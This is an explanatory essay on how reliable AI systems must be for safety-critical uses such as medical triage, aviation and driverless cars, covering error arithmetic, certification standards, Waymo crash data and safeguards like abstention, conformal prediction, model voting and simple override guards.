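The arithmetic that gave the inspection system of Stadelmann and colleagues a 78.5 per cent chance of error over 30 images also applies to agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, for example by reading a patient's records, ordering tests and drafting prescriptions. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the task, the chance of success over n steps is pⁿ. For 100 steps:

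| Accuracy per step | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

To find the accuracy needed for a given chance of success S, take the nth root. For a 99 per cent chance over 100 steps,

p = 0.99^(1/100) ≈ 0.9999

or about one wrong step in 10,000. Even the 30 images would need an accuracy of 99.97 per cent each.

This calculation is too pessimistic when an agent notices its mistakes. If it makes an error at a fraction e of its steps and repairs a share c of those errors before they do harm, its effective error rate is e(1 − c). An agent that errs on 1 per cent of steps and repairs 99 per cent of its errors does as well as one that errs on one step in 10,000 and repairs none. But an agent can repair a mistake only if something reveals it. An error that crashes a program is obvious at once, but a wrong dose that looks plausible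 in a prescription is not. *Architectures of Error* (Chacón Sartori, 2025), a philosophical comparison of human and machine programming, cites work on coding agents that found promising self-correction but also "path dependence", in which agents persist in an early mistake.

Success on one attempt also doesn't guarantee success on the next. Suppose one agent always succeeds at the same 80 tasks in a hundred and always fails at the other 20, while a second has an 80 per cent chance of success at every task. Both average 80 per cent, so an ordinary benchmark gives them the same score. But if each tries every task eight times, the first succeeds all eight times on 80 per cent of tasks and the second on 17 per cent (0.8⁸). The first agent is much better for a hospital, if someone can identify the 20 tasks it fails and avoid giving it those.

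Real models fall somewhere in between, depending on the task. In the maths test by Xin and colleagues, the model got 83 problems wrong at one level of server load, but its final answer changed with the load on only 33 problems, so it must have got at least 50 of the 83 wrong every time. The antibiotic doses were much less stable. Trying again or taking a vote can help with unstable errors, but not with those 50.

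### How the errors differ from human ones

Models often report high confidence when they are wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to choose one of four levels of urgency and to say how confident it was. Of 1,665 confidence ratings, 95.6 per cent were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged. A clinic that sent every case with a lower rating to a human would have sent about 73 cases and caught none of the 23. The models generate these ratings as text on request, and their token probabilities may carry more information. People can be overconfident too, but a nurse who has doubts will often hesitate or fetch a colleague.

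Some of the errors are also ones a person would be unlikely to make. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an asthma scenario in which ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. Even more oddly, the product's suicide-crisis alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they intended to hurt themselves, which clinicians treat as a sign of greater danger.

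The altered surgeon riddle belongs with these, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because Stadelmann and colleagues' example dates from 2025 and they do not name the "reasoning" model that got it wrong. A correct answer today would not prove much either, because developers can add the altered version of a famous riddle to the training data. The model will then answer that one correctly while still failing on the next familiar story with a changed detail. A better test would use new alterations, such as a textbook case of a common disease in which one unusual fact rules out the standard drug.

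Chacón Sartori argues that humans and models make errors for different reasons. Programmers forget, get tired, misjudge risks or work under pressure, and a few write harmful code on purpose, whereas a model's mistakes come from patterns in its training data. He imagines a script that prepares training text and wrongly replaces every "cout", the C++ command for displaying text, with "print", the Python one. A model trained on the result would write faulty C++ every time. He also argues that a model cannot recognise its own failures unless a human has defined them. That seems too strong. Most of the models Kalai and colleagues tested avoided about two-thirds of their wrong answers by comparing two attempts, although people designed the comparison.

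People don't always do better than models. Stadelmann and colleagues note that humans cope badly with large volumes of mixed information, and models don't tire after reading hundreds of charts in a night.

A shared model's blind spots can affect many people at once. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT Health's 40 million daily users had an emergency, and the chatbot under-triaged 8 per cent of them, that would be 3,200 people a day, many with the same few conditions. This repetition makes the errors easier to find. Ramaswamy and colleagues needed only 60 scenarios to discover that ChatGPT Health was unsafe for ketoacidosis and failing lungs, whereas finding the blind spots of a thousand nurses would mean testing each one. But OpenAI can change the model at any time, and somebody then has to run the scenarios again.

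## How low must the error rate be, and can it be demonstrated?

Many members of the Swedish public wanted a medical AI that never misses an emergency. Engineers who design aircraft controls or reactor protection systems instead limit how often a given failure may happen, with stricter limits for failures that have worse consequences. They then look for evidence that the system stays within those limits. For the most dangerous failures, the limit is so low that no feasible amount of testing could confirm that the system meets it.

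### Tolerable failure rates

In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure is one that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Regulators want such failures to be so unlikely that nobody anticipates one during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) considers a type with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If the aircraft has ten subsystems, each with ten possible catastrophic failures, there are a hundred ways to fail catastrophically in those 10 million hours, so each may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours.

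Aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour therefore applies to each kind of failure separately. At that rate, all hundred kinds together would cause a catastrophe about once in 10 million hours. Rushby's imaginary fleet would average roughly one in its lifetime, with only a 37 per cent chance of none. The limits for less serious failures are looser, at about one in 10 million hours for "hazardous" failures and one in 100,000 for "major" ones.

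Many other industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems that contain electronics or software. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), and each level sets a limit on dangerous failures. For a function needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the limit is a probability of failure each time it is needed. For a function in frequent or continuous use, the limit is a rate per hour.

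| Level | Rare use: dangerous failures per demand | Frequent use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

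Choosing the wrong unit can make a dangerous system look acceptable. The model in the nurse's example recommended a tenfold overdose 3 per cent of the time, which falls within SIL 1 if each question counts as a demand. But a hospital that asked it for 100 doses a day would get three such recommendations a day, or 0.125 an hour. That is 12,500 times the highest rate SIL 1 allows for a function in frequent use.

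### The rule of three

Suppose the hospital wants to show that a better model makes a dangerous error in fewer than one in 10,000 answers. It runs n independent tests and finds no dangerous errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital can reject any value of p that would make a clean run less than 5 per cent likely, so the borderline value satisfies

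(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no errors in n tests, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. A hospital would therefore need 30,000 answers without a dangerous error to claim a rate below one in 10,000. An aircraft manufacturer claiming less than one failure in a billion hours would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

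A single error raises the 3 to about 4.7, so the hospital would need about 47,000 answers in total. A model that only just meets the target will usually fail the test. With a true error rate of one in 10,000, it would make an average of three errors in 30,000 answers and have only a 5 per cent chance of making none. To have a 90 per cent chance of making no errors, it would need a true rate of about one in 285,000.

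Showing that a model is even modestly reliable takes more cases than many medical studies include. The Swedish physicians would allow an AI to miss 5 emergencies in 100. To show that a model meets this limit, researchers would have to test it on 59 emergencies in a row without a miss. The respiratory study tested each chatbot on only 50 high-risk cases, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a chatbot met the limit.

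The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Rushby requires each type of case to be as likely in testing as in operation. The conversations in the ChatGPT Health study were not independent, because each scenario was used in 16 of them. Rushby considers it feasible, under the right conditions, to measure software failure rates down to about one in 10,000, and engineers have used this kind of testing on a reactor protection system.

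### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli consider a flight control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. Testing a single copy until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

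Butler and Finelli then examined a possible shortcut, which is to extrapolate from how much a program has improved as programmers removed its bugs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98 per cent after the first correction to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. They fitted a curve to these figures, which predicted that the program would meet the target after 23 corrections. By then the remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Running several separately written programs and taking a vote does not avoid the problem either, because calculating their combined failure rate requires assuming that they fail independently, and no feasible experiment can confirm this at such low rates.

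The argument is weaker for systems that make decisions less often. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second. If a system received only one a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. A dosing model is closer to this system than to an autopilot, and a developer could run 30,000 prompts within hours. But someone has to judge the answers. A pharmacist who spent five minutes on each would need 2,500 hours, and might grow tired and approve a dangerous dose that the test was meant to find.

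Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, published a broader argument in the same year as Butler and Finelli. They considered testing, extrapolation from corrected bugs, redundancy and good engineering practice, and concluded that even combined, this evidence would often fall several orders of magnitude short of the strictest requirements. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that their conclusion still held nearly two decades later. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the procedure for judging the results could be trusted. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a failure probability of one in 10 million per demand, and a proposed newer design needed one in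 a billion, both beyond the range of SIL 4.

A short calculation shows how little a clean record promises by itself. Suppose an assessor knows nothing about a system and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another s hours without one is

t/(t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. An assessor would need to see it run for a billion hours without a failure before concluding that it had an even chance of lasting another billion.

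A program that always treats the same input in the same way can still have a failure rate because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, there is uncertainty about the inputs. Nobody knows in advance exactly which inputs will arrive, or which of the untested ones would trigger a fault. The Therac-25's editing fault, for instance, depended on how quickly an operator typed.

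Other writers often cite the two researchers as having shown that nobody can claim a software failure probability below one in 10,000 or 100,000. The researchers deny proposing any such limit and say that what an engineer can credibly claim depends on the system and the evidence. Where the evidence falls short, they see three honest choices: deploy the system with limited confidence, keep it out of use, or relax the requirement. They regard the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. That seems right, and making that decision is better than certifying a figure that nobody can support.

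### What certifiers accept instead

Aviation authorities approve flight control software mainly on evidence of how engineers specified, built and checked it. Rushby describes DO-178B, a set of industry guidelines that DO-178C has since replaced. DO-178B's levels run from E, the lowest, to A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Level D has 28 objectives, Level C 57, Level B 65 and Level A 66. The work includes showing that the code correctly implements its requirements. At Level A, tests based on the requirements must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

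Rushby asks why eight more objectives should reduce the failure rate from one in 100,000 hours at Level C to one in 10 million at Level B. Littlewood and Strigini raise the same problem with IEC 61508, whose users had not agreed on what failure rate to infer from following the practices recommended for a given SIL. Good practice surely helps, but there is little hard evidence of how much.

Littlewood's answer, which Rushby develops, is to treat this work as evidence that the software may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. A perfect program cannot fail, so

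P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a small program contains a fault, and that a faulty version would fail on one demand in 10,000. The probability of failure on a given demand is then one in a million. Reviews and mathematical proofs reduce the first probability and testing limits the second, so neither has to reach one in a million alone. The two probabilities may be hard to estimate separately, so a cautious assessor can assume that any faulty program always fails, which makes the probability of failure on a given demand 1 per cent.

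This reasoning does not help with a general-purpose language model. Its developers know that it makes errors, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1. The claim then depends entirely on the second factor, which testing can confirm only down to about one in 10,000.

### Why learned models make the evidence harder to produce

A learned model also lacks much of the paperwork that certifiers normally examine. In ordinary software development, engineers break down a requirement for the whole aircraft into requirements for each component and then for each piece of code. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) warns that these requirements may not fully describe how a learned model behaves, because its behaviour depends heavily on its data.

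Code coverage tests lose most of their value too. In a conventional program, an untested branch may hide a fault, so testers make sure that every branch runs. A neural network carries out nearly the same multiplications and additions for every input, so testers can run almost all of the code with a single prompt and still learn very little about how the model will answer the next one.

Certifiers can ask for other evidence, such as how developers selected and labelled the data, whether the data represent the cases the system will meet, and how the model responds to unusual or slightly altered inputs. An EASA-supported research project has worked on methods for all of these. Such evidence can reveal gaps before they hurt anyone, but so far there is no accepted formula for converting it into a failure rate.

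The error rate must be demonstrated again after every update. Littlewood and Strigini point out that failure-free operation of software in one context usually says little about another, similar context. With a conventional program, an engineer can often show that a change leaves other parts untouched, whereas retraining can alter every learned value in a model. The newer model can also be worse, as GPT-5.5 alone was on Microsoft's hard cases. A hospital that has collected 30,000 error-free answers from the old model must start counting again with the new one. It can reuse the same questions, but it needs new ones if the old ones are in the training data.

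### Measuring driverless cars

Safety is easier to measure in driving than in flying because human drivers set a less demanding standard. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. They used a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their result as 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

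At that speed, the human death rate is one in about 3.7 million hours, some 270 times the limit for a single kind of catastrophic failure in an aircraft. The same rate seems far stricter when expressed per decision, because a car that makes ten decisions a second could make only one fatal error in 130 billion to match it.

In 2016, no developer was close to 275 million miles, and the longest record was about 1.3 million. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock's warning that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

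| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The figures in the first row correspond to about 3 crashes for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so a comparison that includes them needs far fewer miles.

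The table does not show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles. A driverless fleet with one or two deaths over that distance could be much safer than human drivers or no safer. The human death rate on the streets where Waymo drives may also differ from the national rate, which includes rural roads and motorways.

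With so few deaths, the result can depend on a single unusual crash. In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after another car hit him, causing him to strike a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). That death falls outside the June figures, but a count that ignores fault would include a crash like it.

There are still good reasons to expect fewer deaths. The software keeps to speed limits and cannot be impaired by alcohol. Waymo's simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, also suggest that its software would have avoided all of them if it had replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent if it had replaced the other driver. But a rare fault could be unusually lethal without adding much to the number of injuries. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven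 past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Unlike one human driver's mistake, a software fault of this kind can affect thousands of cars.

### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo produced the figures in the table, although it publishes the underlying data and has described its methods in peer-reviewed papers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, supports the general result but found a smaller effect. It examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Companies then had to report even very minor crashes to the federal government, but people often did not report them. The team therefore kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

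IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower overall, close to Waymo's own figure. The advantage therefore seems larger for crashes that hurt people than for crashes in general.

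Some of that advantage comes from empty cars, which have nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes in federal records involved a car without passengers. In a sample of more serious crashes, empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that caused an injury. That share was 28 per cent for all driverless cars and 44 per cent for those with passengers. If Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion, it would be about 1.04 per million miles, still 72 per cent below the human benchmark. Waymo also notes that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its rates of airbag-deployment crashes and injury crashes are both 82 per cent below the human benchmark.

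Other drivers seem to cause many of the remaining crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or an airbag deployment and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. The review relied on Waymo's own reports, so it should be read with some caution. When Jang used a language model to read such reports, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the automated car had struck the other vehicle, according to the recorded points of contact. But Jang's analysis of the contact data also favours the driverless cars. In the more serious rear-end crashes, they ran into another vehicle about an eighth as often as another vehicle ran into them, whereas for human drivers the two were equally common.

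None of this shows how safe the latest software is in a new city. Waymo pools crashes from all its software releases, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. It judges a new release by a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to deploy, supported by tests and analysis. Its comparison covers only cities with no appreciable snow and leaves out motorways. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Better public data would help, since Waymo is the only operator that publishes its driverless mileage. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, thinks "the present data collection system isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion.

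### What regulators ask for

The EU, its aviation agency and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all ask developers for evidence of accuracy or safety, but none sets a single permitted error rate for AI. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include those for triage in emergency health care, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose, so two triage products with very different miss rates could both comply.

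The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these rules until as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

The Act applies to aviation through the EU's existing safety law. EASA published its first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025. It expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety, so a manufacturer could not use AI to justify more failures. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers systems that assist or work with people, and two common forms of machine learning, but leaves generative AI for later. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the specifications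 to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

In June 2026 EASA (2026) followed this with draft technical guidance, open for comment until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to more types of AI, including reinforcement learning, and to advanced automation, in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent. Large language models were still under discussion, and EASA put them on the agenda of a September conference as an emerging technology.

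The FDA treats software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, whether or not it uses generative AI. The manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, and riskier devices need more evidence. In November 2024 the agency devoted the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee to generative AI devices. A chatbot that can discuss any illness is hard to assess under these requirements because its maker would have to define the intended use before anyone could choose representative tests.

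The FDA also has a partial answer to the problem of updates. Under guidance it completed in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan for making and testing future changes to an AI device. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. A company that builds its device on another developer's language model may struggle to write such a plan, because it does not control when or how that model changes.

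## Can a fallible model be part of a dependable system?

A hospital cannot show by testing alone that a language model is safe enough for the most dangerous decisions, but it could still use one if something else caught the dangerous errors before they reached a patient. *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (Alexander, 2026) advises organisations to build a wider system around the model to compensate for its failures. Safety engineers already handle human error this way. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) describes human error as "unavoidable but manageable".

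Engineers can have the model decline to answer in doubtful cases or list several possible answers. They can also compare its answers with those of other models, or let a simpler program block its answers.

### Passing on doubtful cases

A system that can abstain takes in a case and returns either an answer or a referral to a person. It answers only if a confidence score reaches a threshold. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, gives the two standard measures of such a rule:

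coverage = cases answered / all cases

selective risk = wrong answers / cases answered

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the risk. Take 1,000 cases in which a model's confidence is 99 per cent on 600, 90 per cent on 300 and 60 per cent on 100. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the hospital can choose among these results:

| Threshold | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
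|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 76 | 7.6% |
| 90% | 900 | 36 | 4% |
| 99% | 600 | 6 | 1% |

Now suppose the model is overconfident, and the answers it gives with 99 per cent confidence are right only 90 per cent of the time. A hospital that chose the strictest threshold, expecting 1 per cent of answers to be wrong, would get 60 wrong answers in 600, or 10 per cent.

Real models with nearly equal confidence can differ widely in accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) recorded almost the same average confidence for GPT-5.6-sol (97.9 per cent) and Gemini-3.1-Pro (97.8 per cent) in a chart-reading quiz, but the first was right 97.1 per cent of the time and the second 84.3 per cent. Calibration also varies by medical specialty. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models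 on 2,000 medical exam questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points in the best-calibrated specialty and 14 in the worst, so a single confidence threshold for a whole hospital would give each department a different error rate.

A hospital can correct a confidence score that is always too high by checking it against past cases, but only if the score helps separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of solving 100 open mathematical problems. Its estimates were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the problems it then solved, so they still carried some information. The choice of score can greatly affect how many questions a model can answer within a given error rate. In *When Should a Language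 Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small model that had to keep its error rate to 10 per cent could answer 0.9 per cent of the questions in one test when the score came from token probabilities, and 46.3 per cent when the model checked its own answers instead.

A hospital can screen out wrong answers better by setting a minimum confidence level than by giving the model an "I don't know" option. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) found GPT-5 well calibrated on 500 ordinary medical questions. They then removed the right answer from each question and added the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose it only 19 per cent of the time. The test is a little unfair, because a model that knows the right answer but cannot find it on the list does not lack information. But GPT-5's confidence also fell, and only 19 per cent of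 its responses were wrong answers with a confidence above 80 per cent. A hospital that rejected responses with lower confidence would have cut wrong answers from 81 per cent of all responses to 19 per cent.

Abstention also loses correct answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash got 91 per cent of 1,000 SimpleQA questions right. When it could abstain, it did so on 29 per cent of the questions it had got wrong and 8 per cent of those it had got right. It gave up about 69 right answers to avoid 26 wrong ones. If its other answers stayed the same, their error rate fell only from 8.9 to 7.0 per cent.

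Sometimes the best response is a question, as with the parent who had not mentioned an insulin injection, but current models evidently differ in when they ask one. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models 200 descriptions of patients, most of them incomplete. Each model could diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. The three models' choices were not unanimous in 137 of the 200 cases. Qwen asked for another fact in half of the cases where the description was already complete.

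A referral protects the patient only if somebody takes the case. *READY or Not* (2026) makes this point about company software, and it applies even more strongly to a clinic with no doctor on duty at night.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities for a new case into a set of possible answers. It guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer, even if the model is badly calibrated.

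The hospital first collects n calibration cases, which are past cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. Each gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly. The hospital then chooses a tolerable miss rate, α, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the one in position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

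This score is the cut-off, q. For a new patient, the set includes every answer whose score (1 minus its probability) is at most q.

With 19 calibration patients and a miss rate of 10 per cent, k is 20 × 0.9, or 18. If the 18th score is 0.80, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.20. Suppose the model gives a new patient with chest pain probabilities of 0.70 for reflux, 0.22 for a heart attack and 0.08 for a strained muscle. The set contains reflux and heart attack, so the doctor knows to check for a heart attack. If the model gives the next patient a probability of 0.95 for reflux, the set contains only reflux.

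If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 19, her score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18/20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the set contains her true diagnosis. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces sets too long to be useful.

Stricter guarantees need more calibration patients. A miss rate of 1 per cent needs at least 99, and a rate of one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999. With fewer patients, k exceeds n, so there is no kth score and the set has to include every possible diagnosis.

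The guarantee is an average over patients, so it can hide missed emergencies just as average accuracy can. If heart attacks are rare enough, the sets could leave out the correct diagnosis for every heart attack patient and still meet the guarantee. The hospital can avoid this by setting a separate cut-off for heart attacks, but it then needs at least 99 heart attack patients in its calibration data.

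The proof also assumes that future patients resemble the calibration patients. If a hospital calibrates in summer, the guarantee no longer applies when flu season begins, but the prediction sets will look the same as before.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) uses a related method to decide whether a medical system should answer a question. The system draws eight answers to each exam question from a small open model, Qwen3-8B. All eight agreed on 746 questions, but the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4 per cent). Voting cannot distinguish these from correct unanimous answers, so the researchers showed the model documents that argued against its answer. Across three sets of questions, the model abandoned 14 to 26.5 per cent of its wrong unanimous answers, but only 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of its correct ones.

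Using this and a second signal, Wang and colleagues could guarantee, with high probability, an error rate of at most 15 per cent on 55 per cent of the unanimous questions. The measured rate was 9 per cent, which is far too high for most life-and-death uses, although a better model would presumably do better. When they pooled the calibration cases from two exams, they could not guarantee anything. It is a strength of the method that it certifies no answers when the evidence is too weak.

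### Several models instead of one

If three models each err on 5 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, at least two of them err on

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7 per cent

of cases. Taking a majority vote would therefore remove about six errors in seven. But suppose that two of the five percentage points are errors that all three models share. Each model then errs independently on another 3 per cent of cases, which adds about 0.3 points, and the vote is wrong on 2.3 per cent. A hundred more models could eliminate the 0.3 but not the 2.

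For two models answering yes-or-no questions, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of cases on which both are wrong as

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With error rates of 5 per cent, the result is 0.25 per cent if ρ is zero and 1.5 per cent if ρ is 0.26.

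The value 0.26 is the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models from different families, using one method of reading a model's internal activations. For models from the same family, the average was 0.36. But mixing families hardly reduced the errors that both models made. The share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with this method and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another. The models' individual error rates affected this share more than mixing families did.

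Other studies have also found that models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

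Voting therefore achieves little. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested it on medical questions, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested it on questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

| Questions | Models voting | Vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Medicine | 12 | 88.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |

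The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because nobody knows for certain which model is best until someone has marked the answers. A vote usually does better than its average member, but it is expensive for what it adds. In the medical test, polling all twelve models cost ten times as much as using the best one.

Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

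For nine models with an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.2, and no number of similar models could raise it above 1/0.391, or 2.6. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by testing models on mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent, so no method of choosing among their answers could be right more than 94.8 per cent of the time. Correlations between pairs of models had predicted only about half as many joint failures.

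Choosing models for their differences helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), committees chosen this way gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable committees on all ten tests. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on a very hard exam where the committees chosen for their differences also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered.

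A hospital would get more from a second model by referring a case to a doctor whenever the two models disagree. If each model errs on 5 per cent of yes-or-no cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.26, about 7 per cent of cases would be referred. Both models would be wrong on another 1.5 per cent of all cases, which would not be referred. That is an improvement on 5 per cent, but a doctor may be less likely to question an error when two models agree on it. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, found that all three members of a committee chose the same wrong answer on an average of 5.9 per cent of radiology questions.

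### A simpler program with a veto

John Rushby, who also studied aviation software, favours a different check, a guard that can override the AI and is simple enough for engineers to understand completely (Bloomfield and Rushby, *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, 2024). The guard examines the AI's proposed action, or takes its own measurements of the surroundings, and then either permits the action or substitutes a safe one. If the guard works, the AI cannot take a forbidden action, however badly it errs.

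Automatic emergency braking is one example. A radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a short program based on the physics of braking stops the car if a collision is near. The program does not need to identify the object. Engineers can give strong assurance that it works within narrow limits, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour.

The guard must not depend on the component it guards. If a self-driving car's camera system fails to detect a pedestrian, a guard that checks the planned route against that system's map of the road will approve a route that hits her. The Therac-20's interlocks protected patients because they did not rely on the machine's faulty software.

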